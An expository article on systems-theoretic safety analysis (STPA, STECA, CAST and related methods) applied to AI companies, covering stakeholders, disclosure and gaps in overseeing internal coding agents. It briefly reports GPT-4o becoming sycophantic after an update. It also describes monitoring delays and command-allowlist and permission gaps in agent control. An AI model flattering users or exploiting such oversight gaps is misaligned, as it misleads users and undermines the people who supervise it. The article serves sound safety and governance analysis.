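# Systems-theoretic methods for analysing safety in AI development

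## Safety as a problem of control in a whole system

Systems-theoretic safety methods examine how people, organisations, rules and machines can together cause harm. Such a combination is usually called a sociotechnical system. Engineers use these methods in aviation, car making, chemical processing and nuclear power. In recent years a small number of researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), including to the companies that build the most capable models. The methods are based on the observation that a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

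One clear example is an accident at a chemical plant in England, which the engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) retells in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* from an account Trevor Kletz published in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of water to a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. This happened just after catalyst had been added to the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents of the reactor went into the atmosphere.

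The low oil was arguably a fault, but it caused harm only because the computer correctly carried out an instruction. More reliable parts would not have prevented the release. Leveson's remedy is a rule for the whole plant that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow. The programmer must therefore make the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Some water was already flowing in the accident, so a working rule would also have to specify a sufficient rate. Such a rule is a safety constraint, a condition that the system must meet to stay out of danger.

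### Why methods that trace failures miss such cases

Two older techniques still dominate much of safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a system, works out how each might fail, and traces the effects. In fault tree analysis (FTA), the engineer starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both techniques treat an accident as a chain of failures, so both lead engineers to strengthen parts, add spares, and put barriers between one failure and the next.

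Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on hazard analysis, list the conditions for analysing a system part by part. Each part must operate independently and behave in the whole as it does alone. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and examining interactions two at a time must be enough. An engineer can find a machine's weight this way, by weighing the pieces and adding up the results. The reactor does not meet these conditions. An FMEA of the plant would list a stuck valve, a dead sensor and a crashed computer, but not a computer that carries out its instructions at a bad moment. Fault trees often have a box labelled "Software Fails", which Leveson calls useless and misleading because most software accidents come from software that is running as its engineers intended.

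Adding backup components can even make matters worse. Leveson cites flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. Every software problem found in the tests came from the extra program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind the older methods hold well enough for the electromechanical systems of earlier decades, but whether they hold for AI is in doubt. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered fault tree analysis and FMEA for a study of AI coding agents used inside the company that built them, and decided against both. A fault tree needs a clear triggering event, but people may lose control of an AI system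 gradually, without one. FMEA examines how parts fail one by one and largely leaves out how they interact. The researchers also could not rely on probabilities, because there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

### The control loop

Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. A controller is any person, team, organisation or program that acts to keep something else, the controlled process, within limits. It does this through control actions, such as approving, restricting or stopping the process, and receives feedback about the process's state. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, which is its working belief about that state, and chooses its next action based on that model.

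Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of the process, and be able to find out what state the process is in. If any one of these conditions is missing, control fails.

*A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Leveson, describes a landing accident at Warsaw in which the control loop failed. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the software on this Airbus A320 blocked them until the aircraft had landed. It inferred a landing from signs such as the weight on the wheels and how fast they turned. The runway was very wet and the wheels slid across the water, so the feedback indicated that the aircraft was still in flight. The software's process model therefore held the value "not landed", and the software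 ignored the pilots' command to use the reversers, although the pilots' process model was correct. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

The same loop describes a safety team that supervises an AI agent. The team is the controller and the agent is the controlled process. The team's control actions include narrowing the agent's permissions and shutting it down. Its feedback is whatever the monitoring system reports, and its process model is what the team believes the agent can do and is doing. Feedback can mislead the team in ways that engineers know from other industries. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because the light on their panel showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Similarly, a record that a safety test ran shows that the testing took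 place, but not what the model would do. Feedback can also be accurate but late. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI reports a 30-minute delay in reviewing the activity of its internal coding agents, which is a long time for a program that writes and runs code.

A control action is unsafe when, in a given context, it creates a dangerous state because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. A loss scenario describes the causes of such a state, such as the wet runway and the software acting on wrong information. The control structure maps all the controllers, control actions and feedback in a system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses "process model" for the whole control loop, while most writers use it only for the controller's belief about the process.

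### Emergence, losses and hazards

An emergent property belongs to a whole and arises from the way its parts interact. In Leveson's example, an engineer can measure a valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time, but can't determine whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. A valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. A system can therefore be unsafe even though its parts are reliable, as the reactor was, and a system with unreliable parts may be safe if it shuts down harmlessly when they fail.

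In AI, a test score is the equivalent of the valve's reliability. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a model's results on benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment (how closely it does what its makers intend) are properties of one component. Good results are necessary but do not establish that the system around the model is safe. Dobbe gives the example of crime-prediction software. Its developers can correct the model's outputs for bias, but officers who use it can still make more arrests in the districts they already over-police, and those arrests become data for the next version.

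Kroll and colleagues argue that even a large language model, which might seem to be a single part with little room for interactions, combines many components, inputs and human choices. An episode at OpenAI supports them. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and the model became sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was withdrawing the update. In a fuller account, it explained that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and no outsider has the data to confirm it. OpenAI already checked its models through formal evaluations, trials on a small number of users, and sessions in which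 its experts tried each model by hand. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted these checks, with some scorn for the last.

To analyse safety as a property of the whole system, an analyst needs a way to state what the system must avoid. The methods do this by distinguishing losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that some stakeholder regards as unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of secrets or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the next city, which the plant's engineers can't control. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard, even on a day when the wind blows out to sea.

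Distinguishing hazards from losses keeps attention on what designers can change and lets them act before anyone is harmed. Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of human control over internal infrastructure or code among the losses for an AI developer. One of the matching hazards is that the safeguards do not fit the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. This mismatch may last for months without causing a loss. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint that safeguards must at all times match or exceed what the model can do. Another constraint applies when prevention fails and requires the company to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

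Leveson and Thomas warn against two common mistakes in listing hazards. The first is to list a cause, such as "brake failure", because naming one cause at this stage hides the others. The second is to list something the system is meant to do, such as "aircraft in flight". By the same reasoning, "the company runs a very capable model" is a poor entry for an AI developer, and the analyst has to specify which condition of running it is unacceptable.

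### Two traditions

Systems theory took shape after the Second World War, and engineers first used it on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Leveson's 2004 article used it to develop an accident model, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in which accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. She built on Jens Rasmussen, who had described safety as the work of a hierarchy running from legislators down to plant staff, and extended the idea of control to the machine itself and the work of designing it. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* followed in 2012. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and several methods are based on it. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify how accidents might happen, in four steps that run from naming losses to writing loss scenarios. They use Causal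 Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to investigate an accident that has already happened, and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from a 2015 thesis by Cody Fleming at MIT, to check a written plan before the system exists.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) comes from separate work by Erik Hollnagel. It deals with how ordinary variations in everyday tasks combine. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review in *Safety Science*, lists both FRAM and STAMP with CAST among four systems methods that researchers have used widely to analyse accidents.

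Leverage points come from another line of work. In *Places to Intervene in a System*, Donella Meadows (1999) ranked twelve kinds of places to change a system, from numbers, the weakest, to goals and mindsets, among the strongest. An earlier version had appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth*. In Nonprofit Quarterly's reprint of *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), Meadows traces the idea to Jay Forrester, her teacher at MIT, who often described searching companies for the spot where a small change would alter everything. Leveson also cites Forrester, as an early example of someone who modelled organisations with concepts from process control, so the two lines of work are related.

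The two traditions start with different questions, however. Suppose that safety reviews at an AI company get shorter before each release. An analyst in Leveson's tradition asks whether anything enforces a minimum: who may delay a release, what information reaches that person, and whether it arrives in time. An analyst in Meadows's tradition asks why the reviews are getting shorter, and may find a loop in which each company's early release pushes its competitors to hurry theirs. The traditions overlap, since Leveson writes at length about how cost pressure weakens defences, and Meadows's list includes rules and flows of information. But the starting point affects the remedy. If the company adds an approval step while the race continues, the new step will come under the same pressure as the old ones. A company that studies only the race may never notice that no one has the authority to stop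 a release.

### An AI company as a system

Leveson's general control structure has legislatures at the top and a physical process at the bottom. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and receives feedback from it. The structure can describe an AI company with a few adjustments.

Legislators and regulators act on the company through law and learn about it from the reports it must file. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Inside the company, the board oversees major safety decisions, and executives decide whether to deploy a model. The safety team sets permissions and alert thresholds, investigates alarms, and can stop an agent. Engineers assign tasks to the agents and review the code the agents write.

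The models are what the rest of the structure is meant to control, but some of them are also controllers. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic developer from public documents and counted fifteen controllers. Six are people or teams, four are pieces of infrastructure such as the sealed environments in which agents run, and five are AI systems that classify, monitor or review the work of other AI systems.

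Outside evaluators supply feedback by testing models, but an analyst should draw them as controllers only if a law or a contract gives them power to delay a release. Customers supply revenue and complaints, and sometimes help steer the product, as when the GPT-4o update used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Rivals neither command the company nor report to it, but they belong in the sketch because they set the pace of development. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that the builders of the leading systems have openly called that pace too fast and said that no single company could slow down by itself.

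Where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings depends on who is doing the analysis. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over. Carlucci and colleagues drew it around the developer, which suits a company examining itself. A legislator would do better to include all the competing developers, because legislation can change the rules for all of them at once.

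### Choosing a method

All the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Yet Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that none described in detail a structured way of identifying and analysing hazards. To fill this gap, an analyst has to choose a method that suits the question and the available material. Carlucci and colleagues recommend STECA, then STPA, then FRAM, so that analysts find gaps in the written plan before anyone builds on it, although they ran the three in parallel and have not tested the order. CAST is used after an accident or a near miss. Leverage-point analysis is most useful once the analyst knows what is going wrong and has to decide what to change.

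| Method | Question it answers | Input it needs | Output it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the written plan give every safety task an owner, the authority to act and a source of feedback? | A plan of operation; for an AI company, its safety framework and the laws that apply to it | Missing or conflicting controls, and a list of what the company would have to disclose to settle the doubts |
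| STPA | How could control fail and let the system enter a hazard? | Agreed losses and enough knowledge of the organisation to draw its control structure | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety constraints |
| FRAM | How could ordinary variation add up to harm while the controls work as designed? | Observation of how people actually do the work | Patterns in which variations combine, and signs of erosion to monitor |
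| CAST | Why did the existing controls not prevent this accident? | Records of the event and the control structure at the time | Causes at every level of the structure, and changes to it |
| Leverage-point analysis | What drives the system's behaviour, and where would a small change alter it? | A model of the system's feedback loops, delays, rules and goals | Candidate interventions, ranked by their likely power |

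## Deciding whose losses count and showing who benefits

An analysis in the STAMP family starts with a list of losses, from which analysts derive the hazards and safety constraints. If that list leaves out a kind of harm, the later steps are unlikely to identify it.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as something that violates or disregards a stakeholder's value, so what counts as a loss depends on whose values are considered. This causes little trouble in aviation, because airlines, pilots and passengers all regard a crash as unacceptable. People disagree far more about the harms of AI. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) applies STPA to software that shortlists job applicants, and lists loss of fairness alongside loss of assets or reputation. An employer and a rejected applicant could agree that a loss of fairness counts and still disagree about whether a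 given shortlist was fair.

The list of losses also depends on whom the analyst asks. Rismani and colleagues analysed three AI systems, including one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. For that system, they met a developer and a data scientist and read a published paper on the project. They listed death or injury, wasted time, damage to the reputation of the physician in charge, and loss of patient privacy. Parents, whom they did not consult, might have added the distress of a false alarm. For image generators that artists use to plan videos, the researchers held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people, including artists. That list begins with losses of creativity and diversity.

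The choice of losses is therefore political as well as technical. Whoever has the authority to choose them decides whose interests the safeguards will serve when interests conflict. The technical work starts once the losses are listed, because whether a given state can lead to a given loss is a question of fact.

### Releasing a new model

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds software flaws much better than its predecessor did, and must decide whether to release it this month. The table sketches the main parties for a typical developer. An analyst studying a real company would have to check every cell.

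| Party | What it may gain | What it may lose | Say in the decision | Evidence it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and board | Revenue, a lead over rivals | Reputation, legal standing | They decide | Everything the company has measured |
| Shareholders | A higher share price | Their investment | They elect some or all directors | Published results and accounts |
| Staff who test the model | A rise in their own shares | Their standing, if they object or miss a danger | They advise, and sometimes can delay | Their own test results |
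| Outside evaluators | Fees and access | Future contracts, if their findings are unwelcome | Whatever a law or contract gives them | Whatever the company lets them test |
| Business customers | Cheaper work, better defences | Data and continuity of service | They can refuse to buy | Published results and their own trials |
| Hospitals with old, flawed software | Earlier warning of their own flaws | Records, services, in the worst case patients | None | Published results |
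| Workers whose tasks the model can do | Perhaps cheaper services | Income | None | Published results |

The hospitals could suffer the gravest losses, yet they have no say and see little of the evidence. A hospital with good technical staff could also use the model to repair its systems, so it would lose something from a long delay. An analyst who asked only the company would probably miss both the danger to the hospital and its interest in early access.

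### Moving the boundary from the company to society

If the system boundary is drawn around the company, the main hazard in this release is that the safeguards against misuse are too weak for the model's abilities. The company can deal with that alone, by improving its filters or restricting who may use the model. How quickly hospitals patch their software is then part of the environment, like the wind around a nuclear plant.

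When the analyst widens the system boundary to include society, the system includes how quickly defenders fix flaws. The hazard becomes attackers finding flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This could happen even if every company's safeguards matched its own model, for instance if several developers released similar models in the same month. No single company can enforce the constraint needed to prevent this hazard. Enforcing it might require giving defenders access before everyone else, and someone with the authority to insist on this.

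The boundary also affects what counts as a loss. If thieves copy the model, the theft is already a loss of intellectual property for the company, but it is a hazard for society because the harm depends on what the thieves do next. The company also counts lost revenue as a loss, but society may lose very little if customers merely move to a rival.

In their study of internal coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues counted only the company's losses. They took developers and company executives as the stakeholders and listed six losses: intellectual property, the integrity of the company's ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal standing, and human control over internal infrastructure or code. They accept that this list appears to understate the stakes, since deaths and a loss of human control over critical infrastructure, or over the planet, are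 losses for society. They left these out because, they argue, mixing company and societal losses would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

The list still covers society's interests indirectly, because breaking the law or the company's own safety policy counts as a loss. But that protects people only as far as existing laws and policies do. If a chatbot made lonely users dependent on it and increased revenue without breaking any rule, none of the six losses would clearly cover the harm.

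The narrow boundary was reasonable for a study of internal agents, but it is a poor choice for a release decision, because most of the people who could be harmed are outside the company. To avoid the diffuse analysis that worries Carlucci and colleagues, an analyst can draw several connected boundaries. Rismani and colleagues drew three for each of their systems, based on where people said they could exercise control, and traced hazards inside one boundary to losses in another. For the image generators, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, because nobody could tell which hazards could be controlled within it. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing a particular storyboard, where an artist chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish.

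### Ulrich's boundary questions

STPA requires a boundary and a list of stakeholders but offers little help in questioning them. Critical systems heuristics, which the social scientist Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s, is a set of questions for that purpose. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) lists twelve, three each on motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. An analyst asks each question twice, first about what is and then about what ought to be. The first question is who the beneficiary is, and who it ought to be.

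Ulrich and Reynolds (2010), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, pose twelve questions about a system. The first nine concern the beneficiaries, decision makers and experts who take part in it. The last three concern everyone it affects without involving them, such as the Makushi people of Guyana, whose region attracts land-use projects in which they have no direct part. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that every approach is partial, both because it covers only some of the relevant considerations and because it serves some parties better than others.

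Three of the questions show how this works for an AI company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient case because it has published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The intended beneficiaries therefore include everyone, and the duty to balance their interests does not rank them. To find out who benefits in practice, an analyst would have to look at decisions in which those interests conflicted, such as a release that was expected to bring in revenue but exposed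 hospitals to attack. A stockholder and a hospital manager would probably also disagree about who should come first.

Ulrich defines the decision maker as whoever can change the measure of success. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters put to stockholders, a company that the seven founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's power over the board depends on the continued consent of the founders and employees.

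The third question is who acts as witness, Ulrich's term for whoever speaks for people who are affected but not involved. The trust is the nearest candidate. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. These are good reasons to respect the trustees' judgement, but they don't make them answerable to a hospital or to a worker who loses income. Someone who thinks affected people ought to have their own representative would find a gap between "is" and "ought" here.

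Ulrich thinks no method can determine the right boundary, and he does not claim that his questions can close such a gap. He sees the choice as a matter of legitimacy, which democratic institutions should settle once people can see what a proposal leaves out. This reliance on democratic institutions is the approach's main weakness inside a company, where executives can answer all twelve questions candidly and change nothing. A reader who had used the questions in interviews complained that they were wordy and hard for ordinary people to use. Ulrich replied that most people manage with the short versions once they understand the intent.

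### A Dutch welfare tool and its public register

Many AI companies publish documents about their models, which raises the question of how much of a system outsiders can reconstruct from them. Some Dutch cities offer a comparable case because they keep public registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested one city's register with people who might need it. They gave the city the fictitious name De Gemeente. Its register described eighteen systems in use and two retired ones.

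The researchers chose Avola, a high-risk system that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers wrote from the text of the law, and legal experts check the result. An outside contractor built it. The register lists the data Avola uses, the laws it implements and how to complain, and states that the caseworker makes the final decision.

Eight people took part in the study, which had five stages:

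1. The researchers interviewed four municipal staff, three who worked on the governance of algorithms and one who managed Avola as a product.
2. They drafted a map of the system from the register, other documents and the interviews.
3. They held a brainstorming workshop with four outsiders. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.
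4. They ran two mapping workshops of three hours each, one for city staff and one for the outsiders. Six of the eight participants attended. Each worked through eleven questions and annotated a large printed copy of the map, then compared notes with the group.
5. The researchers merged the six maps and used the result in an STPA.

The groups added different things to the map. City staff added the politicians who commission both Avola and the register and rely on risk assessments when they approve a system. The civil society staff added routes for complaint, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection"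 on the map.

In the published part of their STPA, the researchers list three losses: citizens are wrongly denied benefits, the system's performance declines, and citizens cannot contest a decision. Their four loss scenarios form a sequence. In the first, out-of-date records lead Avola to a wrong recommendation, and the caseworker accepts it, perhaps believing that a program which simply applies the law cannot be wrong, or lacking the time to justify disagreeing. In the second, the citizen complains, but the city treats each complaint separately, so nobody sees a pattern or asks the contractor for a correction. In the third, the citizen turns to the ombudsman, who cannot explain the decision because the city's documents mention "legal tests" without describing them. In the fourth, outside organisations consider going to court but lack evidence about how often Avola is wrong.

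The register listed the city's assessments of Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the only entry for each was "Yes". The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, and they found no evidence of a violation. However, the answer to the form's question about how the city measured errors was that they were so marginal that "no number can be attached to it".

De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these scenarios. That is plausible, but the study cannot show how much the participants contributed. Some of the crucial details came from the rights assessment, and earlier research had already documented people's tendency to trust automated advice too much. No second team analysed Avola from the register alone. The researchers also do not claim that any of the scenarios happened. No caseworkers, developers or benefit applicants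 took part, although the ombudsman's staff could speak from experience of citizens' complaints.

The study shows AI companies that a few outsiders can examine a control structure in an afternoon and ask questions that insiders may not. It also shows that readers learn little from a bare statement that an assessment took place. It cannot show how often such hazards occur, or that an AI company would give outsiders the access that this city gave. The city answers to an elected council, and its ombudsman has a mandate to investigate it. Avola applies fixed rules to one task, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of uses and its developer keeps changing it. Someone would need to repeat the exercise at an AI developer to find out whether the method works there.

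### What openness about beneficiaries would require

Disclosing a company's controls and lines of authority would show who can stop a release. Readers also need to know who gains if the release goes ahead. At a minimum, the company would have to disclose who owns and controls it, where its money comes from and where it goes, what its staff stand to gain, and who pays the people who evaluate its models.

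Anthropic's filing covers the first of these well. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders will keep about 3.2% of the main class of shares after the offering, which carries about 1.6% of the total vote. Their joint company controls another 50.1%, so together the founders will cast about 61% of the general vote while owning about 22% of that class. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amazon and Google each hold more than 5%. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* also reports that 5% of the company's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". The public's benefit from those shares would depend on how the fund spends the money and who controls it.

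Amazon and Google also stand to gain from Anthropic's growth, both as shareholders and as sellers of computing. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The company reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly from an accounting adjustment to its financing agreements. It spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Kahawatungu puts the total of its named contracts for future computing at roughly $637 billion, with Amazon and Google among the suppliers.

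Staff's financial interests are harder to see. A special class of shares will give employees other than the founders votes on a few matters but no money, so it doesn't show their financial stake. The prospectus lists the holdings of founders, senior executives and directors. Christopher Olah, a founder who leads the company's research into how its models work internally, owns about as many shares as the chief executive. His research provides evidence about safety, so his stake is relevant to weighing that evidence, as is the founders' pledge to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. Such disclosures don't cover the less senior staff who test a model before release. A company could publish how many of the people who can approve or delay a release hold its shares, and how much of their pay depends on the share price.

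The useful facts about evaluators are who pays them, who can end their contract, and whether they need permission to publish. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, but that commitment alone does not establish any of these facts.

An account of who benefits also needs to show who would pay if things went badly. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's filing warns investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the company to obtain insurance. Victims or governments would bear any damages beyond what the company itself could pay.

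All this information is public because Anthropic wants to sell shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its own registration statement confidentially in June 2026 and said it had not decided on timing. Outsiders cannot read a confidential submission. Even a full prospectus treats harm to other people mainly as a risk to the share price, because securities law serves investors.

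Companies may object that more openness would expose their secrets. For monitoring data, which could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing totals or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor under confidentiality. The same arrangement could cover customer contracts and individual pay. Ownership needs less protection because knowing who holds the shares does not help an attacker.

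A widely used model affects almost everyone, so a list of stakeholders has no natural end. Ulrich accepts that nobody can justify a boundary completely, and asks analysts to be open about what they have excluded. One practical rule is to keep adding parties as long as each one adds a new loss or hazard, then publish the list with the reasons for stopping, so that people left out can object.

The most serious difficulty is that disclosure may be useless to those who receive it. Rotterdam's court of auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Anthropic's prospectus runs to 400 pages, about 94 of them on risks, and Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate. De Troya and colleagues suggest writing for intermediaries who can process the material and act on it, such as ombudsmen, journalists, researchers and civil society organisations. Mowshowitz acted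 as an intermediary for his readers within two days of the filing. De Troya and colleagues also cite evidence that keeping a register makes an organisation take stock of its systems, which would be of some use even if few outsiders read the entries.

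## Checking a developer's published safety framework for missing controls

An outsider has to start from an AI company's own documents to find out who there can stop a release. STECA suits this work because it was made for systems that are described in documents but not yet built. Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, tested it on a US Federal Aviation Administration plan for future air traffic control. Urano, in *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, used it to derive safety constraints for drones in civil airspace while the rules for them were still unsettled.

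Engineers call such a plan a concept of operations. It describes what a system is for, who will run it and what each party will do. Fleming and Leveson (2015) observe in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* that these plans are written in ordinary prose, leave many assumptions unstated and have too little detail for most kinds of hazard analysis. An earlier safety assessment of the air traffic plan had listed "Human error" as a cause of danger and recommended extensive testing as the remedy for software errors, but a designer could not tell from either entry what to change.

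A safety framework is about as general as a concept of operations. It describes thresholds, commitments and committees, but gives few details of how staff do the work. For a description of how the company is meant to run, an outsider can read the framework together with the company's risk reports, its system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and the laws that bind it.

### Extracting and testing the control loops

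The analyst starts with hazards and safety constraints, then goes through the documents passage by passage, identifying who or what is acting, what role it has, what it does in that role, and what in the passage justifies this classification. The role can be a controller, a controlled process, a sensor that supplies feedback, or an actuator that carries out a controller's command. Writing down the justification lets other people check the classification.

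According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, but "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. On this description, leadership is the controller and the group is closer to a sensor, because it supplies a judgement but cannot hold the model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the same group as overseeing the framework, so someone who read only that description might think the group has more power.

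The analyst then joins the loops into one control structure and applies three tests.

Every safety constraint needs at least one controller responsible for it, and that controller's other goals must not conflict with it. Under the air traffic plan, controllers had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart en route and also keep each aircraft on its agreed path. These duties conflict if another aircraft is in the way. Fleming and Leveson proposed a rule that separation takes precedence, backed by a more prominent alarm. At an AI company, the executives who decide on a release are usually responsible for revenue as well as safety, so the analyst looks for a rule about which takes precedence.

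A complete control loop needs a controller with a goal, a way to act and feedback. OpenAI has committed to keep reassessing its safeguards. This commitment forms a complete loop only if someone is assigned to do the reassessment, has evidence to use and has the power to act on what they find.

Controllers of the same process must coordinate so that they don't give conflicting commands or hold conflicting beliefs about its state. Under the air traffic plan that Fleming and Leveson analysed, aircraft could receive approved paths from both air traffic controllers and their airline's dispatchers. Fleming and Leveson suggested that dispatchers stop negotiating once a flight is active, which would remove the conflict. A similar conflict would arise at an AI company if a safety team restricted an agent's permissions while a product team granted exceptions.

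Fleming and Leveson report that STECA identifies many more types of dangerous scenario than the traditional early analysis. However, they invented the method, and their detailed comparison covers only part of one plan.

### A generic developer reconstructed from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to their generic developer in a June 2026 workshop paper. No real company publishes a concept of operations, so they wrote one. They drew on the safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on Californian and European law. They left out pending bills because these impose no controls.

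Their first pass established what the plan requires. They recorded each control relationship as a row with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a source of feedback, and marked each element as explicit, implicit or absent. An element is implicit if the documents make no sense without it. Where the documents did not settle a question of governance, the researchers recorded an absence rather than guessing. They made an exception for practices so universal in the industry that nobody would assume they were missing because the documents did not mention them, though the researchers still asked who configures and audits these practices. The resulting model had 21 rows, and the researchers found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete, inconsistent or in doubt.

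In the second pass, the researchers compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, including research on monitoring, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They judged whether this evidence supported each requirement, contradicted it or left it open. They did not change the model in response, so a newspaper report could not fill a gap in a company's stated plan.

Carlucci and colleagues publish the 21 rows and the patterns they found, but not the 50 items or a count of the verdicts. Readers can therefore check the model but can't tell how often the evidence contradicted a requirement and how often there was no evidence. The researchers used a language model to help parse the plan and check sources, and reviewed its output by hand. They accept that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same documents.

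The companies describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so most of the doubts about these controls concern how much of each is done. For example, Anthropic reports that its human reviewers read roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week, and an outsider cannot judge whether that is enough. The companies publish much less about who writes the policies and who coordinates the people applying them.

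### Three patterns of missing control

Four of the modelled control actions have no named executor: maintaining the policy on what the AI model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use (including the quarterly summaries that California requires), pausing or restricting an AI model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. Suppose monitoring reveals an imminent threat on a Friday evening and the company has 24 hours to report it. The documents describe staff who investigate incidents, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody assigned to tell the regulator. The investigators might leave it to the lawyers, who might not yet know about the threat. The researchers say all four loops also lack feedback, but their own table lists the incident itself as a source of feedback for incident reporting, so that loop mainly lacks a controller.

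The next pattern concerns enforcement. The documents describe access controls, sealed environments for agents, lists of permitted commands and automated tests of security-relevant code, but not who writes and maintains the policy behind each. An agent with a list of permitted commands can run anything that begins with an approved prefix, and a person must approve the rest. Engineers might add a prefix whenever approvals slow them down. Even if each addition is reasonable, the list could come to permit far more than anyone intended. Code reviewers would probably miss this because they examine one change at a time, so someone has to be responsible for the list and review it as a whole. These gaps overlap with those in the previous pattern because both include the access policy.

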